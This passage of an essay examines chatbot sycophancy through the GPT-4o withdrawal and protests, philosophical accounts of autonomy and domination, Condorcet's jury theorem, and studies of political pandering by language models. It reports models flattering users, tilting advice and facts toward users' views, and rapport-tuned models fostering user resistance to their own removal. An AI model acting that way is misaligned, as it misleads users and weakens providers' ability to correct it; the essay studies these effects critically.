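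It works only if the chatbot will tell an angry user to wait. A system trained to please might instead improve the wording of the cruel message, so the people who could gain most from help under stress are also very vulnerable to flattery. None of the trials above tested decisions made under stress.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers (Willison, 2025). By 12 August, GPT-4o was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that anger over the new model's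 colder manner had forced the reversal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had missed. If that figure includes free users, it understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users.

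The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust". Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition and that several wrongful-death lawsuits against the company mention the model. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI went ahead on the announced date, though its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use the model through the company's programming interface.

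One interpretation is that attachment can protect a flattering system from correction. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so replacing GPT-4o was partly a correction. Users' protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI also credits these users' feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

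OpenAI had withdrawn the extreme update of April 2025 months before the protests, so the protesters were not defending it, and many had reasons unrelated to affection. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Others objected mainly to having no choice, and Lai concludes that the lack of choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages are weak evidence about GPT-4o users in general.

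These interpretations are compatible, because users can have a good claim to some things and not others. Someone who has built a business or a daily routine around a model can reasonably ask for proper notice and help switching to another, even if the attachment began with flattery. Their claim to keep the model indefinitely is much weaker, especially if the model harms other users. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the old model without giving most users time to adjust, and an abrupt removal is likely to provoke resistance whether or not the model was good for them.

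The protest also doesn't show how much of the attachment came from flattery rather than from humour, familiarity or useful work. A provider could investigate this by offering attached users a model that was just as warm but told them when they were wrong, then asking after a few months whether they still wanted the old one back.

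## Whether comfort can be a form of control

The users who wanted GPT-4o back were fond of it, and some depended on it, but nobody had forced them to use it. If anyone controlled them, it was by making compliance pleasant and effort unnecessary. Whether comfort can control people in this way depends mostly on what freedom is, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

### Tocqueville's mild despotism

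In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville asked what oppression would look like in a country of equals. He compared it with the tyranny of the Roman emperors, who could take a man's property or his life but left most people's daily affairs alone. He expected a democratic despotism to be milder, to reach much further, and to "degrade men without tormenting them".

Tocqueville imagined an "immense and tutelary power" standing above the citizens. It keeps them safe, anticipates their needs, makes their pleasures easier to obtain and manages their main concerns. Parents do much the same, but they are preparing a child for adulthood, whereas this power tries to keep citizens in childhood. Every service it performs makes their own decisions "less useful and less frequent", so they gradually lose the habit of deciding. He thought "despotism" and "tyranny" were the wrong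 words for this and admitted that he could not find the right one. Later writers called it "soft despotism".

In his account, citizens accept this power partly because they live apart from one another. Each cares about family and friends, pursues small private pleasures and barely notices the rest of the country. They also want two incompatible things, to be led and to remain free. An elected guardian seems to offer both, because they can console themselves that they chose it.

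Tocqueville preferred an elected guardian to an unelected one but did not think elections would solve the problem. Citizens vote rarely, while the guardian acts for them every day in small matters, where he thought losing freedom was especially dangerous. He also argued that people who have given up managing their own affairs would be bad at choosing who should manage them. He expected the arrangement to end eventually, with the nation either creating freer institutions or submitting to a single master.

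Part of this description fits chatbots well, as with the manager who lets her chatbot draft the awkward messages. But Tocqueville's guardian is a state, and it also wears people down with petty rules until they stop trying. A chatbot that pleases its users doesn't do that. Tocqueville thought democratic despotism would be worst in the hands of people who answered to nobody, and users do not elect the companies that run their chatbots. These companies have far less power than his imagined state, but the public also has less say over how they use that power.

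### Huxley, Han and two recent versions

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that conditions children to like the lives it has assigned to them and gives adults a pleasant drug. In a letter to George Orwell (extracted on Boing Boing, 2012), Huxley predicted that the world's rulers would soon find infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis more efficient than "clubs and prisons", and that they could satisfy their lust for power by "suggesting people into loving their servitude". In Huxley's version, someone plans the control, and it begins before people are old enough to judge it. Most people who use chatbots today formed their tastes and opinions without them. Children who grow up with chatbots will be closer to Huxley's case, though they will still have no planner like the state in the novel.

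The philosopher Byung-Chul Han describes a form of control that needs no planner. In *Psychopolitics*, Han (2017) argues that power in today's economy now works through people's freedom instead of forbidding things. People drive themselves to achieve more, so that each is both master and slave, and they hand over personal data without being asked. He compares clicking "Like" to saying "Amen". A review excerpted by The Living Library quotes his view that this kind of power "works through pleasing and fulfilling" and aims to make people dependent. His article for Our World, *Why revolution is no longer possible*, contrasts this power with that of factory owners, whom workers could see and resist.

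The part of Han's theory about pleasing people resembles approval optimisation, but the rest fits less well. His typical subject is anxious, overworked and close to burnout rather than comfortable. His claim that nobody can identify an opponent is also doubtful for AI. When GPT-4o disappeared, its users knew within hours which company to blame, and they forced it to back down.

Cosmos Institute also draws on Tocqueville's second fear, the tyranny of the majority, by which he meant social pressure to think as others do. In his day the state managed people's affairs while public opinion influenced their thoughts, and a person could keep some distance from both. An AI assistant combines the two. Elena, the journalist in the essay, relies on one assistant for both help with her tasks and suggestions for her opinions. Her rivals use the same assistant and receive the same consensus, so nobody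 writes the story that would have challenged it.

The essay also defends delay. Tocqueville valued "forms", meaning procedures such as a jury's deliberation, and Cosmos Institute interprets them as pauses in which people can ask whether what they want is worth wanting. An assistant that answers immediately removes that pause. Tocqueville's own reason was more political, because he thought forms were valuable chiefly for slowing down the powerful and giving the weak time to look around. A chatbot that paused before every answer might make its users more thoughtful, but it would do little to restrain its provider.

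*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes the most benign version of control through comfort, in which a hypothetical future AI is far more capable than people and acts in their best interests. As its advice improved, ignoring it would become irrational, because people who insisted on deciding for themselves would get worse results. People would end up as if under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a court puts a guardian in charge of an adult's money and life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, even while performing on world tours.

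Krook starts from the assumption that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy, so his paper will not persuade anyone who would trade some independence for, say, a much longer life. The analogy with Spears is also imperfect, because she told the court she wanted her life back, and almost everyone agrees that controlling a competent adult against her will needs a strong justification. It is harder to judge an arrangement that the person would not want to end.

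### The argument in premises

These writers disagree about who holds the power, or whether anybody does. Their shared reasoning, applied to a chatbot user, runs roughly as follows.

1. A contented user lets an AI system guide more and more of the decisions that depend on her values.
2. This guidance shapes what she believes, wants or is able to do.
3. Being free takes more than contentment and the absence of force.
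4. Her reliance deprives her of whatever else freedom requires.
5. Because she is comfortable, she has little reason to notice or resist.
6. She is therefore less free than before, and whoever directs the system has power over her.

The first two premises are empirical, and so far the measured effects on typical users have been small. Premise 5 is plausible, although some users do notice flattery and guard against it. Many people will object to premise 3. If freedom means only that nobody obstructs you, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, then a contented user who can still browse other sources is completely free, and the argument fails.

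The conclusion also combines two claims, that comfort makes people less independent and that it controls them. A man who forgets how to cook because he lives above a good restaurant may be less independent, but the restaurant owner does not control him. Control requires someone, or perhaps something, that can direct what he does.

### One user under four accounts of freedom

Suppose Ruth, a school librarian, talks over most of her decisions with a chatbot. With its encouragement she has turned down a promotion, stopped seeing a friend she found tiring, and decided how to vote on a local tax. The chatbot nearly always supports whatever she is leaning towards. She knows this and likes it, and says she has never been happier. Three years ago she would have discussed these decisions with her sister, who tends to argue.

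#### Endorsement on reflection

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't. If he acts on the craving, he acts against the will he wants to have. Ruth has no such conflict, because she wants to consult the chatbot and is glad that she wants to. Frankfurt also thought it didn't matter where a person's desires came from, as long as the person identified with them. On his account, Ruth has lost nothing, while a person who stays on a companion app until two in the morning after resolving not to has lost something.

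Gerald Dworkin agreed that autonomy involves reflecting on one's desires, but added that the reflection must be the person's own, since manipulation or hypnosis can produce approval as easily as desire. Suppose Ruth wonders whether she relies on the chatbot too much and asks it. It tells her she is "using a tool wisely", so she feels reassured and carries on. Her approval now depends partly on the influence she was trying to assess. Under Dworkin's condition this is a loss of autonomy, though it could be quite limited. If she had asked her sister instead and reached the same answer, her approval would count as her own.

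John Christman holds, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after learning how she came to have it and thinking about that clearly. If Ruth were shown three years of her conversations and told that training had favoured supportive replies because users liked them, she might not mind, since she wanted a quieter life anyway. Or she might be dismayed to find that each time she had mentioned enjoying a challenge, the chatbot had praised her for protecting her peace. By Christman's test, she has lost autonomy only in the second case. The Reddit user who abandoned an overpraised project reacted with much the same dismay.

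Researchers could test this directly by showing users such a history and asking what they now think of their choices, though any shift in their preferences would also affect their answers.

#### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person realising it. He distinguished them from deliberate efforts to want less, such as a Stoic might make, and from learning through experience. Adaptive preferences should reverse when the missing option returns.

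Ruth's refusal of the promotion is not an adaptive preference. She could have taken the job, and Elster argued that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to, necessity cannot have shaped the wish to do it. Her indifference to long conversations with her sister may be adaptive, like the fox's, if the two have drifted apart, the conversations have become awkward, and Ruth has since decided that she never enjoyed them much. If her sister stays for two weeks and Ruth is soon enjoying their arguments again, her earlier indifference was probably adaptive.

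On Elster's account, a user loses something only if her options shrank before her preferences changed. The account doesn't cover preference shift, in which a chatbot changes what she wants while every option stays open.

#### Relational and substantive autonomy

Other philosophers deny that autonomy depends only on a person's attitudes. In relational theories, it also depends on a person's relationships. Many of these theories come from feminist philosophers thinking about women raised to defer. In some versions, good relationships help people develop and keep the skills of self-direction. In stronger ones, such as Marina Oshana's, a person must have real authority over her life, and someone in a subservient position lacks autonomy however much she approves of her position. Theories with requirements like this, beyond the person's own approval, are called substantive.

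Andrea Westlund's version is easier to apply to Ruth. She thinks autonomous people are ready to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. Suppose the sister asks why Ruth turned down the promotion. If Ruth can explain that she values her afternoons with the children at school more than the money, the decision is hers even though a chatbot helped. If she can only say that she talked it through and it felt right, and further questions annoy her, she lacks that readiness. A chatbot that always agrees gives her no practice answering such questions.

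These theories explain most directly how somebody can lose autonomy without minding, but they set a demanding standard. Under a requirement as strong as Oshana's, a monk who has freely vowed obedience isn't autonomous, which many people would find hard to accept. And plenty of people who have never used a chatbot can't explain their major decisions very well.

#### Non-domination

The republican tradition in political thought (unrelated to the American party) defines freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to another's unchecked power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this idea to social media and advertising algorithms, using a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Under this test, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is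 still unfree, because the master could start at any time. But an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking his drinks cupboard need not be dominated, because the restriction serves his own aim of staying sober.

Ruth's provider can change the model she consults whenever it likes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so the first part of the test is met if the provider could use Ruth's trust to steer her and nobody could stop it, even if it never does so. It is harder to show that the provider could do this "with impunity". OpenAI withdrew that update after a public outcry, but that was the company's choice, and users had no way to force it.

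Hamilton sometimes describes algorithms themselves as dominating people. He also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who point out that algorithms have no will of their own and conclude that rule by algorithm could even reduce domination if citizens could contest its decisions. With current chatbots, it seems better to treat the provider as the one with power, since the provider has purposes and can change the system.

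On this account, Ruth has lost something before any harm occurs, and we can say so without judging her state of mind. Comfort is therefore not the control itself, since she would be just as dominated if she needed an equally powerful but rude chatbot. Comfort matters because it makes her less likely to demand protection.

The account's breadth is also its main weakness. Hamilton accepts that newspapers and television raise the same concern. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view of freedom as non-interference, argue that someone's power over others reduces their freedom only to the extent that it makes interference more likely. If the provider would lose its reputation by manipulating Ruth and will almost certainly never try, they would say she is only slightly less free.

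The accounts also imply different remedies.

| Account | Ruth is less free if | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | She wishes she relied on the chatbot less | Support in acting on that wish |
| Dworkin | The chatbot has distorted her reflection about relying on it | A second opinion from elsewhere |
| Christman | She would disown her wants after learning their history | Access to that history |
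| Elster | She stopped wanting things because they became hard to get | Making those things available again |
| Relational | She cannot answer for her decisions or lacks real authority over them | People who question her, and a position from which she can refuse |
| Non-domination | The provider can steer her and answers to nobody | Limits that users or courts can enforce |

A blunter chatbot might help Ruth explain her decisions, but it would leave the provider's power over her unchanged. A strict law on providers would reduce that power without making her better at deciding. Showing that comfort controls her, rather than merely weakening her judgment, requires combining two of the accounts. She must have lost some ability to check the system's influence, and someone must be able to direct that influence without being accountable for it.

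### Is this paternalistic?

Ruth could reply that her happiness is her own business. This is a serious objection because people have often used theories of "real" freedom to justify bullying others. Berlin warned that a ruler who claims to know what people truly want can coerce them and call it liberation.

One answer is that judging a choice differs from interfering with it. A doctor can think that a patient is making a mistake by refusing an operation and still respect the refusal. This answer succeeds. Defenders of non-domination can also reply that a tenant whose landlord can evict her at any time is insecure even if she loves the flat, and that saying so doesn't criticize her for loving it.

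Krook answers with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South, including the writer George Fitzhugh, claimed that slaves were happy and so had no reason to be freed. Contentment evidently can't settle whether someone is free. But Krook also argues that captives cannot be truly happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. If that is right, Fitzhugh's claim was false, and the example is weak evidence about people who really are content. It does give a reason to ask who is reporting the contentment, since Ruth speaks for herself but a provider citing retention figures speaks for its users.

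These answers still give Ruth's own opinion considerable weight. A critic has to identify a particular loss, such as a decision she can't explain, and can't infer one from her comfort. Offering her information or a second opinion is also much easier to justify than overruling her. A provider that switched from giving people what they liked to giving them what it considered good for them could end up closer to Tocqueville's guardian, who insists on being "the only arbiter" of their happiness.

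### Choosing to delegate

Ruth might also say that she has chosen to let the chatbot decide. Dworkin would allow this in principle. He thought that wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make a person less autonomous.

Delegation is clearly sensible for many decisions. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He then imagines a car that refuses, for safety reasons, to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. This is a weaker objection to delegation than it seems, because the owner delegated the driving, not the decision about whether the party was worth the risk. An override button would solve the problem.

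John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Ruth has done nothing so final, since she can still decide the next question herself. But while a monk makes a single decision to hand over his life, Ruth made several hundred small ones, each about one evening, and may never have considered what they added up to.

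Suppose that delegating a decision gets Ruth a result worth 1 point more than she would have achieved alone, but that deciding for herself would have given her practice worth 0.02 points on each of her next 100 decisions, or 2 points in all. Delegating leaves her 1 point better off if we count only that evening, but 1 point worse off once we include the lost practice.

But this holds only if she makes those 100 decisions herself. If she delegates them too, the practice is useless and delegating is always the better choice. The argument from lost skill therefore depends on the chance that she will one day need the skill because the chatbot has changed, disappeared or started giving bad advice. Someone who thinks she should make her own decisions even if she never needs to must argue, as Krook does, that doing so is valuable in itself.

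The delegation objection holds when people know what they are handing over, can tell whether the delegation is going well, and can take it back. Ruth may not meet the second condition. She can tell whether a driverless car has crashed, but nobody can easily tell her whether she was right to drop her friend. The chatbot's approval is poor evidence that she was, because the chatbot would probably have approved of the opposite choice too.

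### Teachers and traditions

Parents, teachers and religions shape people before they can object, and few of us regard that as a loss of freedom. It is unclear why a chatbot's influence would make someone less free if a teacher's did not.

Cosmos Institute replies that a good teacher sets questions to prepare pupils to set their own. People can also revise what they inherit from a living tradition. But a tutelary power, however kind, would let people depend on it forever. Tocqueville makes essentially the same contrast between such a power and parents.

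Teachers try to make their pupils independent, but we also accept influences that don't have this aim. An accountant doesn't try to make clients independent, and most religions hope their members will stay. A chatbot can also teach very well, as when a pupil asks it to explain long division and then solves the next ten problems alone. The distinction between fostering independence and fostering dependence therefore separates good uses of AI from bad ones, but it doesn't show that AI is worse than people.

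It may be more useful to ask whether an influence leaves people able to judge it. The headmistress taught Ruth to read critically, and Ruth later used that skill to reject some of the headmistress's opinions. Competing influences also help. A child has several teachers, who disagree with one another and with the child's parents. The essay's point about Elena's rivals has some force because a whole profession that consults only one assistant loses this protection, even if the assistant is a good teacher.

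The objection is right that every person is first shaped by someone else. Critics therefore cannot fault an AI system merely because it suggests ideas before its users have thought of any.

### Earlier alarms

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would ruin people's memories. Later critics worried about novels and television. Tocqueville's chapter was also used to support an earlier warning. In 1956 the economist Friedrich Hayek recommended it for its insight into the psychological effects of the welfare state, according to a reprint from that year, *The Despotism of Democratic Nations*.

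Seventy years later, generous welfare states do not seem to have turned their citizens into children. In Denmark and Sweden, which have two of the most extensive, about 84% of eligible voters voted in the 2022 national elections. Tocqueville expected people under soft despotism to go on voting, so turnout alone would not have impressed him, but both countries also have very active voluntary associations, which he regarded as one of the main defences of liberty. Fears about social media may have been exaggerated as well. Hamilton acknowledges that recent research dispels at least some of them, though he thinks a company's ability to influence its users is a problem whether or not it has radicalised anyone.

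Defenders of the current alarm about chatbots argue that the technology is different because it responds to one person's worries, remembers them and adapts, while a television channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone. That difference is real, but earlier media also differed from their predecessors in real ways. The record of past warnings is also less reassuring than it seems. Writing probably did weaken memory, and literate societies decided that the exchange was worthwhile. We may also forget the warnings that proved right, because a change no longer looks like a loss once people accept it.

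Past false alarms are a good reason for initial scepticism and for asking for measurements, but they cannot show that this alarm is false. They also do not affect the claim about non-domination, which concerns the power a provider has today rather than what will happen to its users.

### Leaving

The strongest objection to calling a chatbot's influence control is that its users can leave. Ruth can close the window, cancel her subscription or switch to a competitor without official penalty, whereas Tocqueville's citizens could not opt out of a state that taxed them and enforced its rules. The objection also bears on non-domination, because a provider whose customers can easily leave has a reason to treat them well.

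Hamilton gives two replies, both about online platforms in general. The first is that leaving requires giving up too much, since someone who wanted to avoid Google's data collection entirely would have to abandon most of the internet, and possibly a job. This is much less convincing for chatbots, because two weeks without AI assistants made no measurable difference to the working hours or mood of regular ChatGPT users who were willing to stop. Leaving may become harder as employers build assistants into ordinary work, or as chatbots accumulate years of personal history that users cannot take with them.

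Ruth could move to another provider tomorrow, but she doesn't want to, and if the new provider's model had also been selected for user approval, she would be exchanging one agreeable adviser for another. Still, her contentment doesn't lock her in, so the exit objection defeats the claim that she lives under anything like a despotism. A weaker form of power remains, which lasts as long as she is satisfied and which she could end in an afternoon.

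Hamilton's second reply is harder to answer. If enough people let a few companies' systems shape their opinions, the politicians they elect and the laws that follow will affect everyone. Ruth's sister, who has never used a chatbot, will pay the local tax if it passes.

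## Effects on voting, debate and collective decisions

Suppose the tax on Ruth's ballot would pay for a flood barrier. Whether the town should build it depends partly on facts, such as how often the river will flood, and partly on how much people should pay to protect other people's houses. Ruth tells her chatbot she leans against it, and it gives her four reasons to vote no and one to vote yes. A neighbour who leans the other way gets the opposite mix. Neither of them talks to anyone who disagrees. By polling day both are more certain of their views, and they no longer agree on how likely a flood is.

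### How private flattery could reach an institution

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens tell institutions what they want and know by voting, petitioning, protesting, commenting on proposals or dealing with officials. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies weigh these inputs and reach decisions. In the feedback stage, these institutions announce and explain the decisions, and citizens use what they learn to object or vote differently next time. The loop works only if inputs affect decisions and citizens can understand the explanations well enough to contest them.

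Flattery could interfere with every stage. When the council consults residents about the barrier, it receives confident letters from both sides. It can't tell that they rely on different flood estimates, so it mistakes a disagreement about facts for a clash of values. Councillors who try out their plans on an agreeable assistant hear fewer objections. Then the town rejects the barrier, the river floods, and the council publishes an engineer's report. Ruth asks her chatbot what the report means, and it tells her that no barrier would have coped. This last failure may be the most serious, because voters can correct a bad decision at the next election only if they find out that it was bad.

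Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that reinforcing people's views becomes a problem for society only if several conditions hold. AI assistants must replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalisation must be widespread, and providers must gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

The condition about disagreement is the least certain. The same draft acknowledges that media have mostly strengthened existing views since at least the 1940 American election, that recent fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated, and that people's face-to-face circles are more politically segregated than their online ones. Ruth's is a bad case because she used to talk to an argumentative sister, but someone whose friends all vote the same way might hear more counterarguments from a chatbot, even a flattering one that offers only one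 for every four arguments on the user's side.

### Sameness or division

The draft's first two threats seem to contradict each other, because the first would make people's views more alike and the second would divide people. *Belief homogenisation* means that many people rely on a few similarly trained models, so public debate contains fewer arguments and fewer ways of describing a problem. *Belief reinforcement* means that assistants adapt to each user and make existing views harder to revise.

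Only reinforcement follows directly from optimising for user approval. Homogenisation has other causes too. Training for helpfulness and safety favours uncontroversial answers, and training on tasks with checkable solutions makes models reason in fewer different ways. A model that was not trained to please users could therefore still give many people the same few arguments.

There is some evidence that a model's default outlook influences people. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reports an experiment in which AI-written history summaries slightly shifted readers' political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. A newspaper's rivals can publicly challenge a slanted account of history, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that nobody else sees a chatbot's answer, so a slant that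 reaches millions of people may go unchallenged.

They call the two threats "compatible but distinct", which is partly right. Ruth and her neighbour could reach opposite conclusions using the same framing, which would make the debate both narrow and bitter. For example, both might write to the council about taxes and house prices without mentioning the village downstream, which would get the diverted water.

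But the threats do conflict on one measurable question, whether people's positions move closer together or further apart. Suppose Ruth's support for the barrier is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and her neighbour's is 80. Without flattery, the chatbot would give both of them an answer at 50. Because it flatters, it moves halfway towards each user, giving Ruth an answer at 35 and her neighbour one at 65. If each of them then moves a third of the way towards the answer they got, Ruth ends at 25 and her neighbour at 75. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 50, even though the chatbot told them different things.

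Flattery would drive users with opposing views further apart only if something moved them beyond their existing positions. The chatbot might take a more extreme position than the user's own, or users might respond to the balance of arguments instead of the chatbot's overall position. For example, a user who hears four reasons on her side might decide that her case is stronger than she thought. Finding out whether people become more polarised therefore requires experiments on people, not only tests of whether chatbots adapt their politics to the user.

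### What a majority vote can and cannot correct

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives a way to compare the two threats. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right and a wrong answer, and each has the same chance p of voting correctly, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 51 to 101

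where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. If p is 60%, about 61 people vote correctly on average. The number typically varies by about 5, so it rarely falls below 51.

| How people vote | Chance that each voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 60% | 98% |
| 21 copy one adviser, 80 judge independently | 60% | 71% |
| All copy one adviser | 60% | 60% |
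| All judge independently, but flattery has misled some | 49% | 42% |

In the middle two rows, the adviser is also right 60% of the time. The group judges worse even though no individual does, because everyone who copies the adviser makes the same mistake at once. Most of the loss in the group's accuracy occurs when only about a fifth of the voters copy.

Copying can also harm the group even when it is sensible for each person. A voter who is right 60% of the time does better by copying an adviser who is right 80% of the time. But if everyone copies the same adviser, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%. Copying helps the group only if the adviser is right more than 98% of the time. An AI might be that accurate on arithmetic, but is unlikely to be on the effects of a new tax.

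The last row rests on the strong assumption that flattery turns enough right votes into wrong ones to lower voters' accuracy from 60% to 49%. A chatbot that merely confirms what each person already thinks doesn't do that. Ruth would be more confident, but she would vote the same way, and the majority would still be right 98% of the time. This kind of flattery even protects a group from the errors of a shared adviser, because it leaves people's different opinions unchanged.

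*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest when flattery could change votes. In the model, an AI has more information about the facts than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. The tilt does the most damage when people's beliefs differ from what they would like to believe, and little when the two match, as in an echo chamber. For example, if Ruth hates paying taxes but suspects that the river is dangerous, a chatbot that plays down the danger could talk her out of a correct belief.

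Knowing that an AI flatters its users helps people only partly. In the model, those who expect flattery can discount its predictable part, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. People who don't expect flattery mistake it for information, which produces polarisation.

Flattery could also harm collective decisions by keeping voters' judgment from improving. Suppose the question about the barrier is hard, so voters start out right 49% of the time, and arguing with one another would raise this to 55%. The majority's chance of being right would rise from 42% to 84%. If everyone consults an agreeable chatbot instead of arguing, the town misses that gain even though nobody's judgment has got worse.

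Condorcet's assumptions rarely hold in real elections. Voters have always shared newspapers, parties and relatives, so their errors were never independent, and the realistic starting point is well below 98%. Many political questions have no right answer in his sense, including how much Ruth owes to people who live by the river. The theorem also doesn't account for how strongly people hold their views. If an electorate reaches the right result by 51 votes to 50, but each side is certain that the other is lying, the next decision may be much harder. This is closer to the damage that flattery is supposed to cause.

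### Do chatbots adapt their politics to the user?

Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil put controversial political questions to 21 language models, first with no information about the user and then with a user on the left or right. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, reports that all 21 moved towards the user's side. GPT-5 Nano and Gemma 3 27B moved furthest, and Llama 3.1 8B moved least. The answers left out facts and opinions the user would not have liked, though they were not false. The models adapted more on public safety and the economy than on corruption and democratic institutions.

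The same test produced evidence of homogenisation. Without information about the user, all of the 21 models except Grok 4.1 answered to the left of the researchers' midpoint, though some only slightly. Most of these models would therefore give much the same slant to people who never mention politics, while giving those who do an answer closer to their own views.

*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, tested whether ChatGPT and Grok would infer users' politics from conversation. The researchers had another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to a progressive left-wing one, in three tones. The characters discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. Depending on the conditions, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. They also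 recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for the most extreme characters.

These figures probably overstate what happens to ordinary users. The researchers instructed the characters to argue for their position, to try to convert the chatbot, and to stop when they had succeeded or given up. Someone who only asks how postal votes are counted puts much less pressure on the chatbot. The preprint has also not been peer reviewed.

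*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used real conversations from only 38 people, who had each used GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks and made about 90 requests on average. When the researchers gave the model these histories and asked it new questions, it became more likely to mirror a person's political outlook only if it could infer that outlook accurately. A history of requests about recipes and spreadsheets may therefore have little effect on political mirroring.

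Some adaptation to users is useful, because a farmer and a commuter who ask about a fuel tax need different information. An audit of 16 million chatbot answers about an election found that the models were sensitive to steering (described in Fortune, 2025). Its researchers acknowledged a trade-off between responding to users and staying neutral. One of them, Cen, suggested that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

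Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. He used tens of thousands of survey responses to examine how chatbots shape political conversations. According to The Living Library's excerpt, he found that Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four steered hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when they had information about the user's politics.

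A critic at UnHerd called the analysis "at best, questionable" and objected to the label "center-right" for Grok. But the analysis's main finding does not contradict the audits. The chatbot in the flood example adapted to Ruth and was also more moderate than she was. Comparing the answers it gave Ruth and her neighbour would show pandering, while comparing its answer to Ruth with her own view would show moderation.

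### Experiments on political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports the most direct experiments, three in total with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate one group's views on gun control and question another's, and gave it no instructions for a third group. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

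Conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot made them less so. People preferred the validating chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the questioning one was highly biased.

The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts for or against the participant's view, and others only agreed or disagreed, without giving facts. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds up, providers have more freedom than the argument about approval suggests, because they could make chatbots less polarising by changing the selection of facts and still keep the warm manner that users like.

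The group whose chatbot had no special instructions matters most for judging current products. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on attitudes. Their results therefore show what a chatbot could do if a provider made it more flattering or a user asked it to be, but not that ordinary chatbots already radicalise people.

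Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary flattery on a much wider range of choices. Their 1,510 American participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot was either a standard one or one that the researchers had told to make people feel confident in their leaning. Half the chats in each group used GPT-5.2 and half GPT-4o.

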